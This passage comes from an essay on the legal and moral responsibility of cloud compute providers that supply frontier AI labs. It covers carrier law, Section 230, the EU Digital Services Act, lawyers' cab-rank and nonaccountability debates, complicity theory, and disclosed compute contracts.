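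The groups that had intervened on the FCC's side did not seek Supreme Court review by the August 2025 deadline. In Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review of FCC Open Internet Rules* (2025), one of their lawyers said that the Sixth Circuit's ruling conflicts with those of two other appeals courts and that they expect to raise the issue in a future case. The ruling also left state net neutrality laws in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. If the FCC's old position later prevailed, it would do little to make compute providers carriers, because that position put cloud computing among the unregulated services.

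The FCC's reason for not regulating computing has held up less well than its conclusion. *How to Regulate the Cloud* puts the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two-thirds and describes the market as unregulated. That might persuade a legislature to act, but it would not change the result under Wilkey's test, which depends on how a firm deals with its customers and does not require a monopoly.

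### One GPU and one cluster

The 1996 classification keeps the FCC from regulating compute providers as carriers, but the *NARUC* test is still a good measure of how closely a provider's conduct resembles a carrier's. That resemblance depends on what the provider sells.

Suppose a graduate student rents one GPU for six hours to train a model that recognises birdsong. She opens an account with a payment card, accepts the terms on the provider's website and pays the listed price. This fits the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of cloud computing, quoted in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, which says customers can set it up "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction".

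No law compels the provider to accept the student, but under Wilkey's test it is enough if the provider accepts nearly everyone in practice. Like a carrier, it may turn her away when all its chips are in use. Free credits for university researchers resemble the cable companies' lower rates for non-commercial customers. The private discounts that large clouds negotiate with big spenders are harder to defend, because no public purpose explains them. But the student pays the listed price, and if other small customers do too, hourly rental probably passes the first part of the test. A provider that vetted each applicant individually before granting access to its scarcest chips would probably fail it.

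The second part is harder. The student chooses the program and the recordings, so the content is hers, but the provider does not carry it to anyone. Wilkey interpreted messages broadly, accepting that a customer might convey one simply by deciding whether to transmit, but he still required a transmission. A GPU processes the customer's data and returns something different, much as a mill turns grain into flour. Millers were among the regulated trades in *Munn*, so a business that processes its customers' goods can still be a public trade, but it is not a carrier of communications.

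Suppose a frontier lab wants a hundred thousand GPUs in one building for five years. Lawyers for the two sides negotiate the price, the delivery date and the conditions under which either can leave, while engineers plan the power supply and the network around the lab's training runs. These are individualised decisions about whether and on what terms to deal. The arrangement also resembles the dispatch business Wilkey imagined, with its long contracts and attention to each client's needs, except that a single client may fill the whole site.

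The provider could answer that *NARUC I* allows for specialised carriers. Only a few companies need a cluster of that size, and a provider willing to build one for any of them arguably offers its service to everyone who could use it. But even if it turned nobody away, it would still set terms case by case. To behave like a carrier, it would have to publish a price per chip and a standard notice period, and allocate new buildings to labs in the order they asked.

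Long reservations also conflict with the FCC's rules for keeping leased cable capacity open, because a lab that reserves a whole data center for years leaves none of it for other customers, such as students. The FCC gave part-time customers priority on at least one channel so that long-term lessees could not monopolise the capacity. Wilkey thought this was consistent with carrier status because it protected access for everyone.

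Under *NARUC II* and *Carlin*, a firm can be a carrier in some of its activities and not in others. A provider that sells both hourly rental and dedicated clusters therefore has, at most, a carrier-like business in hourly rental and a private one in dedicated clusters.

### What providers' terms reserve

AWS's short acceptable use policy, adopted in July 2021, forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm, promoting child sexual abuse, attacking computer systems and sending spam. Google Cloud's policy has prohibited many of the same things, including malware and unauthorised access. Microsoft's terms have also restricted uses in which a service failure could cause death, serious injury or severe environmental damage.

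The companies also reserve broad powers to cut off customers. AWS's standard customer agreement has allowed it to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determines that the customer's use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It has also allowed AWS to end the agreement for any reason with thirty days' notice. Google's standard terms have given customers who break its policy 24 hours to correct the problem before suspension, and have allowed faster suspension in emergencies. A frontier lab with a large contract may negotiate different terms.

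Most of the listed prohibitions cover familiar abuses of rented servers. A lab that trains a model capable of helping someone make a weapon does not obviously breach them, unless the training itself is illegal or the lab encourages the harm. A provider that wanted to stop the training would probably have to use its general power to suspend or terminate, a discretion that a telephone company did not have under *Brophy*.

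Under *NARUC I*, a provider that has the power to refuse service but never uses it would not be disqualified as a common carrier, because the test depends on what the provider does in practice. But because it could refuse, the provider cannot claim that it was compelled to serve a customer.

These prohibitions can be hard to enforce because the largest providers let customers shut them out, as Lu (2025) describes in *Compute Monitoring*. Microsoft's customers can keep their own encryption keys, and AWS sells a form of *confidential computing*, which isolates data in protected hardware while the machine is working on it. AWS's own staff cannot reach the customer's data in that system, even for maintenance. The provider then cannot see the content, but it designed and sells the feature that prevents it from doing so. Providers still have the usage data they already hold.

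### Shields without a duty to serve

In 1996 Congress gave online services a protection that carriers had received only in part, without requiring them to serve everyone in return. Section 230 of the Communications Act prevents courts from treating an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. The definition includes services that give multiple users access to a computer server, which fits cloud companies well. The section also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a service can choose what it carries and still not be treated as the publisher of what others provide.

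Suppose a lab's chatbot, running on rented compute, falsely accuses a real person of a crime. The lab may struggle to use Section 230 as a defense, because the statute does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create or develop, and the lab's own model generated the accusation. The compute provider has a stronger argument for Section 230 protection, since the words came from someone else's system.

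Section 230 offers providers less protection when the harm does not come from publishing. Suppose a criminal uses the lab's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the provider for continuing to supply a lab it knew was careless. The provider could argue that the attack consisted of information from a third party, and a court might take that argument seriously. But the hospital is suing over the supply of computing power, and its claim does not depend on the provider having published anything. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Section 230 did not apply because the parents objected to the product's design. Section 230 also does not block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

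Copyright law has its own protection for service providers, section 512 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998. It covers services that transmit material, cache it, store it for users or link to it. A host keeps its protection only if it removes infringing material promptly once it learns of it, does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, and has a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The host does not have to search for infringement, but it must act once somebody reports it, so the rule is closer to the one for bookshops than the one for telephone companies. Section 512 could protect a provider when a lab stores pirated books on its disks. It is less clear that it covers the copies that chips make in memory during training, and it does not protect against claims unrelated to copyright.

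The Supreme Court has since made this shield less necessary. In March 2026, it ruled for Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its subscribers' copyright infringement. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that all nine justices agreed on the result, though two did not join the majority's reasoning. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* explains that a provider is not liable for contributing to infringement merely because it knows customers will use its service to infringe. The provider must have intended the infringement, either by inducing it or by selling a service tailored to it.

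*Cox* is probably the best recent authority for the neutrality defense. The Sixth Circuit reads federal law to mean that a broadband company like Cox is not a common carrier, yet the Supreme Court did not hold Cox responsible for customers it could have refused. The rule would also help a provider with a dedicated cluster, because a data center can be tailored to one lab without being tailored to copyright infringement. However, the decision concerns only copyright, and other areas of law have their own rules on when it is wrong to help someone.

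The European Union's Digital Services Act limits liability according to the type of service. Article 4 protects mere conduits, Article 5 protects caching and Article 6 protects hosting, of which the preamble gives cloud computing as an example. A host is not liable for illegal information it stores for a customer if it does not know about the information and acts promptly once it does. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, so providers may leave customers' conduct unexamined until they learn of something illegal. But under Article 7 a service does not lose its protection merely because it investigates in good faith on its own initiative, so a provider cannot claim that it has to avoid looking at its customers' conduct to stay protected.

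The European Court of Justice had already decided, under the Act's predecessor, that only a neutral host qualifies for the exemption. In *Google France* (2010), trademark owners complained about advertisements that Google displayed beside its search results. The court held that a host's role must be "merely technical, automatic and passive", which implies that it neither knows nor controls the data it stores. Google did not lose the exemption by charging for advertisements and setting the terms, but helping to write the advertisements might count against it. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the court added that an online marketplace takes an active role when it helps sellers promote their offers or improve the presentation of those offers. Even a passive host can lose protection if it knew of facts that should have alerted a diligent business to the illegality.

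The student's provider would pass this test easily. A provider whose engineers spend months tuning a lab's training runs is in one sense more active than Google or eBay, but those engineers may work on cables and scheduling without learning anything about the data. European judges would have to decide whether such help amounts to knowledge or control. If it does not, even a custom-built cluster could count as passive hosting, a result more generous to the provider than the one under the *NARUC* test.

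The exemption is also limited to liability for information that a customer provides and the host stores. A lab uploads its training data, but the trained model is created on the provider's machines, and running it involves much more than storage. The model may also be lawful to possess but cause harm when somebody uses it. The injured person's complaint would then be about the use, and a rule about stored illegal content might not apply. Without the exemption, the provider would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, where it might well win.

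### A cloud supplier in court

An American case has begun to test how the ordinary law applies. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, and Google over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to the company's characters. According to her complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), two former Google engineers had founded the company, and from 2023 Google Cloud supplied the chips that powered its language model. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in the company and providing it with services did not amount to aiding and abetting. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was not a product.

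In May 2025 the judge in a suit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide let every claim proceed except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She wrote that access to Google Cloud's technical infrastructure supported the theory that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that the claim against Google as the maker of a component part survived partly for that reason and partly because Google had allegedly contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.

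The judge also thought the allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. Google employees had allegedly warned about an earlier chatbot, built by the same engineers, that Google declined to release. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judge could not consider at this stage whether anyone had since fixed the problem, and that such evidence might change the result.

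The ruling decided only that the claims could go forward, since a court at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Google had also done much more than supply chips. It had employed the founders and had allegedly built an early version of the model, and in 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology. A provider that had supplied only computing power could cite all of these differences in its defense, but one that invests in a lab or develops models alongside it would have fewer to cite.

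## Can a supplier that is free to refuse disclaim responsibility?

Section 230 and similar protections limit only what a court may order, so a company can win its lawsuit and still be morally to blame. How much blame it deserves depends a great deal on whether it had a choice. A telephone company can say that it had to connect a swindler's calls, but a compute provider agreed to serve its lab, so people can fairly ask why it did.

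The *argument from freedom to refuse* turns that thought into an objection to the neutrality defense:

1. Someone who could have refused to help, at a cost they could reasonably bear, has chosen to help.
2. Anyone who chooses to help with something that foreseeably puts other people at risk owes those people a reason.
3. No law makes a compute provider serve a frontier lab, and refusing one would cost it only revenue.
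4. So a provider that serves a frontier lab owes a reason for serving it.

A provider that is free to refuse a lab has to justify supplying it. The provider may have an excellent reason, for instance that this lab takes more care than any other. Saying that it serves everyone isn't enough, because it chose that policy and has to explain why the choice was a good one.

### Why compulsion excuses

*The Moral Accountability of Advocates* (Heffernan, 1986) distinguishes *accountability*, which is whether someone owes an explanation, from *justification*, which is whether the explanation is any good. If a robber forces a bank clerk to open the safe, the theft is the robber's act, and it would be unfair to ask the clerk to justify it. On Heffernan's account, such coercion removes accountability, so the question of justification does not arise.

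A legal duty to serve excuses a supplier for a somewhat different reason, because it moves responsibility to a body with the authority to decide. When a legislature makes a telephone company connect everyone, it has weighed the fraud this allows against the value of a telephone service open to all, and voters can hold it to account for the result. A compute provider that serves a lab by choice can't shift responsibility this way, since no such body made the decision for it.

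A supplier compelled by law is excused only for what the law requires. A phone company with a duty to connect the swindler's calls would have no excuse for giving him a discount. The cost of refusing also matters, but losing money does not count as compulsion, because then every well-paid accomplice would have an excuse. SpaceX therefore could not claim it was compelled just because refusing Anthropic would mean losing its monthly payments.

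Managers may reply that they owe the money to their shareholders. In *The Moral Responsibility of the Corporate Lawyer*, McMorrow and Scheuer (2010) consider a version of this reply, in which an executive claims not to be responsible for what he does on the company's behalf. They point out that a corporation can act only through its agents, so if the role excused every agent, nobody could criticise anything a corporation did.

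Most suppliers that are legally required to serve customers chose to enter the business, since nobody has to found a telephone company. The founders can still disclaim responsibility because they made that choice before they knew who would call, and the law then prevented them from refusing service. This helps the defense, because a supplier with no legal duty to serve might try to put itself in the same position. Lawyers have long argued about whether that is possible, because some of them must take the clients who come to them and others may turn clients away.

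### The barrister's excuse

In England and Wales this duty applies to barristers, the lawyers who specialise in arguing cases in court. Their regulator, the Bar Standards Board (2023), generally requires a self-employed barrister to take on suitable work whoever the client is, whatever the case is about, and whatever the barrister thinks of the client's character or cause. This is called the *cab-rank rule*, after taxis that take passengers in the order they arrive. The work must suit the barrister's experience, seniority and field, and there are exceptions, including some about fees, which the Bar Council's *Refusing work on basis of fees* (2005) explains.

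The rule protects the barrister as well as the client. In *Rondel v. Worsley* (1969), a House of Lords judge reasoned that no sensible person could think less of a barrister for acting when he had to. On this reasoning, if barristers could "pick and choose", their reputations might suffer and unpopular clients might struggle to find representation. Bradley Wendel quotes this passage in *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics* (2006) and describes the rule as a way to stop observers from inferring that a lawyer shares the client's guilt. The Bar of Northern Ireland's *Access to Justice* likewise says that barristers do not choose their clients and do not associate themselves with their clients' opinions or behaviour.

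Thomas Erskine, who defended the radical writer Thomas Paine in 1792, offered an older rationale. He argued that an advocate who turns down a case because of what he thinks of it "assumes the character of the Judge". This is the established rationale in court, but the English bar has not always followed it. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?*, which quotes Erskine, reports that the Bar Council strongly discouraged English barristers from defending the Nazis accused at Nuremberg.

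The rule is also easier to avoid than it sounds. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal profession's regulators, said in a discussion paper that the exemptions were "in the gift of the barrister". It warned that people who call the rule an important support for access to justice might be exaggerating, according to Legal Futures' *"Relatively straightforward" for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*. Barristers' clerks, who manage their diaries, have also been known to steer cases towards particular barristers to help those barristers' careers. A barrister who could easily have avoided a case by claiming to be too busy has a weaker excuse for taking it than the rule suggests.

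Barristers cannot use the cab-rank rule as an excuse for taking work in foreign courts, because the rule does not cover it. Happold (2021), in *The cab rank rule*, discusses barristers who had made headlines by accepting controversial cases abroad. In January 2021 David Perry, a London barrister, agreed to prosecute pro-democracy campaigners in Hong Kong, then withdrew after criticism from the British foreign secretary and others. The job would have been much the same as his work in London, but because he was free to refuse it, people wanted to know why he had accepted.

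In March 2023 some lawyers objected to the duty itself. More than 140 signed a Declaration of Conscience, promising to withhold their services from new fossil-fuel projects and from legal action against peaceful climate protesters, according to Lawyers Are Responsible (2023), the group behind it. Gould notes in the *Law Gazette* that the signatories included solicitors, academics, trainees and law graduates. Solicitors, who advise clients and prepare cases, may already choose whom to act for, so their promise broke no rule. But eighteen barristers also signed, according to Kingsley Napley's *Should 'good' barristers be allowed to decline to act for 'bad' clients?* (2023), and so declared that they would break the cab-rank rule. Some reported themselves to the Bar Standards Board, which decided that May to take no action unless they refused instructions.

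JURIST's *UK barristers call upon government to address climate crisis* (2023) reports the signatories' argument that present laws cause "climate injustice" and could eventually threaten the rule of law. If they are right, a barrister who obeys the rule can still say that he had to act, but someone could reply that he ought to have disobeyed. A legal duty is most convincing as an excuse when it is reasonable. The solicitors had no duty to weigh against their consciences, so they had to justify whatever they did, including acting for an oil company. Compute providers are in the same position because they too are free to refuse.

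### Lawyers who may choose

American lawyers may also choose their clients, Wendel explains, unless a court appoints them, and even then they may decline a client or cause they find repugnant enough to affect their work. Under their model rules of conduct, representing a client still "does not constitute an endorsement" of the client's views or activities. Wendel calls this a "curious non-rule" because it gives lawyers some of the barrister's protection without the barrister's duty.

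The legal profession used to take a stricter view, applying the argument from freedom to refuse to its own members. The American Bar Association's canons of 1908 said that no lawyer had to act for everyone who asked, so a lawyer who advised on questionable transactions or brought questionable suits was responsible for doing so, and could not escape that responsibility "by urging as an excuse" that he was following instructions. McMorrow and Scheuer quote the canon at length.

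In 1978 the law professor Murray Schwartz named the opposite view the *principle of nonaccountability*. Under this principle, a lawyer who acts as an advocate and stays within the profession's rules is not legally, professionally or morally accountable for their methods or results. Schwartz compared the principle to a demurrer, a pleading that there is no case to answer even if every allegation is true. A justification or an excuse, by contrast, is an answer to the case. A compute provider makes the same kind of claim as a demurrer when it says its customers' conduct is none of its business.

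But as Heffernan notes, Schwartz limited the principle to advocates and denied that lawyers in other roles could claim the same immunity. An advocate faces an opponent before a judge who decides the case, whereas a lawyer who drafts a contract and a firm that rents out GPUs have no opponent or judge.

Stephen Pepper's *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986) extended the defense beyond the courtroom. Pepper starts from the value of individual choice. People need the law to carry out their plans, and the legal system is so complicated that most can use it only through a lawyer. If lawyers turn away clients whose lawful plans they dislike, those clients lose part of their citizenship, and the country is ruled by what Pepper called an "oligarchy of lawyers". *The Role of Attorney Conscience* spells out the democratic side of the argument, which is that lawyers who screen clients answer to nobody,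 whereas legislators answer to the public for the laws they make. Pepper still left room for conscientious objection in extreme cases.

The philosopher David Luban replied the same year in *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986). The title comes from Aristophanes' comedy, in which the women of Greece refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men stop fighting. Luban argued that it can be good for people to choose freely even when what they choose is not good. Societies have always restrained lawful but harmful plans by informal means, and one of the most common is other people's refusal to help. A lawyer who refuses to help a client do something lawful but cruel is using the same freedom as a friend who refuses to lend the client a van to do it.

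In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban accepted that a role can sometimes excuse a wrong, but only if the lawyer can show that a duty required the act, that the role needs that duty, that the institution needs that role, and that the institution does enough good. The excuse can be no stronger than the case for the institution. Luban thought the American adversary system, in which two partisan lawyers argue before a neutral judge, was defensible mainly because nobody had shown that the alternatives were better. He considered that defense too weak to excuse serious wrongs in ordinary civil cases, but he allowed criminal defenders more leeway because they protect individuals from the power of the state.

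In 1993, Monroe Freedman, a law professor famous for defending zealous advocacy, published a column challenging Michael Tigar to explain why he was representing John Demjanjuk. The United States had accused Demjanjuk, a retired car worker in Ohio, of having been "Ivan the Terrible", a guard at the Treblinka death camp. Freedman believed that choosing a client is a moral decision that a lawyer should be ready to justify to others. But once the lawyer has accepted the client, he thought, nobody should blame the lawyer for fighting as hard as the law permits. Freedman thought it proper for a defense lawyer to discredit a truthful witness, but he would not take rape cases himself because he did not want to do that to a victim.

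Tigar answered Freedman's column two weeks later in *Setting the Record Straight on the Defense of John Demjanjuk*. He argued, among other things, that the American government had withheld evidence that Demjanjuk was not Ivan. Whether or not he accepted Freedman's right to ask, Tigar gave a reason for helping this client in particular, which is a better answer than saying that everybody deserves a lawyer.

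Wendel thought Freedman's position was inconsistent. If the value of the legal system protects a lawyer from criticism for his tactics, it is hard to see why it should not also protect his choice of client. Wendel argued that we should either defend all of a lawyer's decisions by the rules of legal practice or judge each one on its merits. The same objection applies to a compute provider that switches arguments when it suits, cutting off spammers because of what they do but claiming neutrality when asked about a frontier lab.

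Wendel has since rejected the principle of nonaccountability, although he still defends lawyers who act for unpopular clients. In *Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession*, Wendel (2025) says that being accountable means owing others a justification and does not imply wrongdoing. Lawyers need not publish their reasons, since they may have to keep a client's secrets, but they should have reasons they could offer. He mentions Ronald Sullivan, a Harvard professor who was asked why he represented the film producer Harvey Weinstein. In Wendel's view, Sullivan missed the point of the question, because people already knew that everyone deserves a lawyer and wanted to know why Sullivan had taken this case.

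### Work without a judge

Most of this debate concerns trials, but renting compute to a lab is closer to the work of business lawyers, who help clients do new things. McMorrow and Scheuer argue that nonaccountability is weakest for these lawyers. A merger has no neutral judge to correct one side's excesses, and the workers and towns it affects are usually not represented in the negotiations. Nor is the lawyer protecting anyone from the state. Business lawyers therefore have to defend their work by what they help clients do. Helping a tobacco company write a policy against sexual harassment is easier to defend than helping it sell cigarettes in a country with few regulations, though both may be legal.

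The legal ethicist Stephen Gillers wrote that a lawyer working outside the system that decides people's rights is as morally vulnerable as anyone who supplies "a skill or product essential to the client's purpose". That description could also cover compute providers.

In 1997 the bank Credit Suisse asked the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore for "strategic advice" about its handling of gold that the Nazis had looted. Twelve of the firm's junior lawyers objected in a memo that the firm would be helping the bank limit the consequences of what it had done, when the victims were owed justice. Wendel stresses that they did not accuse the firm of planning to break the law or the profession's rules. Cravath was free to refuse the work, and these lawyers did not think the client's right to advice was an adequate answer to their objection.

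### Can a supplier bind itself?

A compute provider could accept all this and still argue that it is bound by a promise, a role it has taken on, or a contract, rather than by law.

Suppose a provider publicly promises to rent to any lawful customer at published prices, including labs that compete with its own. Someone who makes a promise should not keep reconsidering whether it is worth keeping. John Rawls, whom Wendel uses to explain the lawyer's position, compared this to baseball, where a batter may think the game would be better with four strikes but can't ask for a fourth one for himself. Anyone who objects to a particular move should criticize the rules of the game. Wendel applies this to American lawyers and suggests that one who sincerely accepts a cab-rank principle should be safe from moral criticism for taking any particular client. If that is true of a lawyer with no legal duty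 to serve, it might also be true of a provider.

I would not call this a bad argument, but it needs more than a press release.

A provider can change the promise on its website at any time, whereas a barrister cannot repeal the cab-rank rule. Keeping the promise is therefore partly a continuing decision, at least towards customers the provider has not yet accepted. The provider's responsibility also depends on what it promised. A hardware shop may promise to sell kitchen knives to any adult, but if a customer says he is going to stab his brother, the promise does not excuse selling him one.

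So the promise gives the provider a justification, but the provider must defend it as a policy, by showing that a world in which providers serve all lawful labs is better than one in which they choose their customers. When it makes the promise, the provider becomes responsible for the kinds of customer it could foresee. It takes on further responsibility if it later learns something that would have stopped it from promising and can still change the policy. The promise supports an excuse only when a customer has relied on it and turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted.

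The provider's second option is to argue from its role, as Pepper did. On this view, society benefits when the owners of essential equipment leave judgments about its use to others. Pepper's worry about an oligarchy applies more strongly to compute providers than to lawyers. A client whom one lawyer turns away can try thousands of others, but few firms can supply a hundred thousand GPUs in one building. If those firms refuse a lab, they may end its research without a vote or a hearing. A friend who won't lend his van has much less power than the owner of the only vans in town, so Luban's reply is weaker here.

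The difficulty is at the other end of Luban's chain. A barrister can leave the judging to a judge, who hears the other side before ruling against it. Heffernan argues that whether an advocate may act for a bad cause depends on this safeguard, because courts screen out many unjustifiable claims and an advocate's conscience matters most where that screening is likely to fail. Nobody holds a hearing before a lab starts a training run. Governments can regulate labs, and where they do so well, the provider can defer to them much as a barrister defers to a judge. But if they have not regulated a new danger, that may only be because they have not got round to it.

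What a customer loses when a supplier refuses also matters. Access to a court protects people's other rights, so white lawyers in the American South did damage in the 1950s and 1960s when nearly all of them refused to represent civil rights plaintiffs. The student with her birdsong recordings has a similar but weaker claim to service, since she may have no other way to do her research. A company that wants a larger cluster than its rivals has a commercial interest that may be important, but citizenship does not depend on it.

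The argument from role therefore also yields a justification that rests on facts outside the provider. The provider becomes responsible when it takes up the role, and has to reconsider if the facts change, for instance if it discovers that nobody is supervising the labs. It must also act as the role requires, and a provider that invests in one lab and bars others from its scarcest chips can hardly say that society relies on it not to choose.

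The third reply appeals to contract, and it comes closest to showing that the provider is compelled to supply. A provider that has signed a five-year agreement may learn in the second year that the lab is careless. Cutting the lab off could breach the contract, expose the provider to heavy damages and leave other businesses that depend on the lab without service. The provider also has a moral reason to keep its word, so it may be right to continue supplying the lab even if it would have been wrong to sign had it known.

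But the provider was free to refuse until it signed, and its main responsibility lies in that decision. Freedman placed the lawyer's moral decision at the same point, before taking on the client. The provider is responsible for what it knew then, what it would have learned from reasonable inquiries, and the terms it accepted. If it gave up its usual power to suspend customers in order to win a frontier lab's business, it chose that constraint. Similarly, criminal law generally denies the defense of duress to someone who recklessly joined a violent gang and then committed a crime because the gang threatened him.

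Once a provider has signed, the contract can excuse carrying on, or justify it if keeping to the contract prevents greater harm, but only for a limited time. A provider can usually pay to leave a contract, and the worse the lab's conduct, the more the provider should be willing to pay. American lawyers may withdraw when a client insists on something they find repugnant, though in a lawsuit the court can order them to stay. A provider with a 90-day exit, like SpaceX's, can use the contract as a defense for about 90 days, and one with a non-cancelable contract can use it for longer, but neither can use it to defend renewing, because renewal is a new choice.

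### How much blame follows

Even if none of these replies fully excuses the provider, it doesn't follow that the provider shares the lab's guilt. Philosophers who study complicity, meaning responsibility for helping with someone else's wrong, disagree about what makes a helper blameworthy.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), starts from cases in which no individual makes a difference. Thousands of Allied airmen took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned much the same without any one of them. Kutz holds that each is accountable anyway, because each intentionally took part in what they did together. By this reasoning, a provider that knowingly joins in a wrongful project is accountable even if, as suppliers often argue, the customer would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

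Kutz's account is easier on a provider in another respect, because it depends on what the helper meant to take part in. Engineers who design a data center around a lab's training run intend the training to succeed, so if the training is reckless, they are taking part in a wrong. If the lab trains its model responsibly and later releases it without proper tests, the provider took part in the training but not obviously in the release. Kutz treats people who knowingly assist a wrong without sharing its aim as harder cases than people who join in. He also thinks what someone owes depends on who is asking, so an injured person might be entitled to an explanation or help from a provider that no court should punish.

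Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), break the question into parts and combine them. In outline, their formula is:

> blame for helping = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

*Responsibility* covers how voluntary the help was and what the helper knew, or should have known, about the wrong and their part in it. *Badness* is how serious the main wrong is. *Contribution* depends on factors such as how essential the help was and how close it was to the wrong. *Shared purpose* is the extent to which the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. The formula shows how these parts affect one another, but it cannot produce a score because there are no units for measuring them.

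Freedom to refuse affects only one of these factors, voluntariness. If a provider was compelled to supply, its blame falls close to zero whatever the other factors are. If it was free to refuse, its blame depends on those other factors. The provider that rented the student her GPU acted freely, but if she had secretly been training something harmful, it knew nothing and could hardly have found out, so its blame would be close to zero. A provider that builds a lab's main cluster contributes far more. It may not know whether the lab's model is dangerous, so its blame depends heavily on what it ought to have asked. And if the lab took every reasonable precaution and the harm was bad luck, there was no wrong for the provider to be complicit in.

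Lepora and Goodin also argue that helping with a wrong can be the right thing to do. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps in Zaire. The people who had organised the killing largely controlled the camps and used the aid to rebuild their strength. Some agencies left, but others stayed because the refugees would otherwise have gone hungry. Those that stayed could admit that they were helping murderers and still argue that leaving would have been worse.

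A compute provider could make a similar case for serving a lab it has doubts about, perhaps because the lab is more careful than the rivals that would otherwise overtake it. That might be a good justification, but the provider would have to compare the labs and judge what they do with the compute. It could then no longer claim to disregard how customers use its service.

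## Does it matter that the customers are few and known?

A parcel carrier can plead ignorance because it takes sealed boxes from thousands of strangers and never opens them. A compute provider knows the frontier labs it serves. It negotiates each large contract individually, sometimes builds a data center for a single lab, and may own part of the company. Whether it knows enough to share the blame for what the lab does is harder to settle, though American courts have recently favored suppliers on that question.

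### How few there are

In the third quarter of 2026, one customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX's filing calls it only "Customer B", but Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg it was Anthropic. The customer pays SpaceX's AI division for compute. *SpaceX-Aktie*, a German stock-market report, puts SpaceX's revenue for the quarter at $14.58 billion and the AI division's at $7.56 billion. Customer B therefore paid about $5 billion, two-thirds of the division's revenue.

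Microsoft depends less on one lab. It received $10 billion from OpenAI in the same quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That total included payments for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's own sales, but Microsoft did not say how much came from each.

For the other providers, the best guide is *backlog*, the revenue that customers have contracted for but the provider has not yet earned. CoreWeave reported a backlog of about $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026 and named OpenAI among the customers that had expanded their business with it. A year earlier, no customer made up more than about 35% of the backlog, down from about 85% at the start of 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a machine-written summary. On that call, CoreWeave (2025) told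 investors that nine of its ten largest customers had signed more than one contract, so it had seen how those nine behaved before signing with them again.

Oracle's backlog reached $664 billion in September 2026, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. That total does not show how much belongs to AI labs. But an analyst who welcomed the results said Oracle must keep persuading investors that its growth "isn't just an OpenAI story anymore", so investors evidently suspected that the growth depended on OpenAI.

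This concentration affects the ignorance ground in two ways. A provider with a million small customers cannot look closely at each, but SpaceX could easily afford to assign a whole team to Anthropic. SpaceX also has a strong motive not to ask awkward questions, since the wrong answer could cost it a third of its revenue.

### Minimums and maximums

Anthropic described its largest contracts in the S-1 it made public on 26 October 2026. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The terms in the table below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except the amount for Google. That comes from an amended filing a week later, which raised it from $114.5 billion, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

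| Provider | Amount | Minimum or maximum | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Minimum | July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum | May 2033 | If Microsoft commits such a breach, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
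| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Maximum | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the chips. If it spends less than $110 billion with Amazon, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. Its SpaceX contract is for "up to" $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, Hindustan Times reports. After the initial periods, Anthropic could end that contract with 90 days' notice and would then owe a little over $9 billion. SpaceX therefore can't count on receiving the full amount, unlike Google, whose contract has a similar headline value.

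Other announcements also need careful reading. In a November 2025 release carried by Business Wire, CoreWeave put OpenAI's total commitments at "up to" about $22.4 billion. That would have been 40% of CoreWeave's backlog at the time, but supposedly no customer accounted for more than about 35%. Presumably OpenAI had already used some of the $22.4 billion, or some of it was not firm enough to count toward the backlog.

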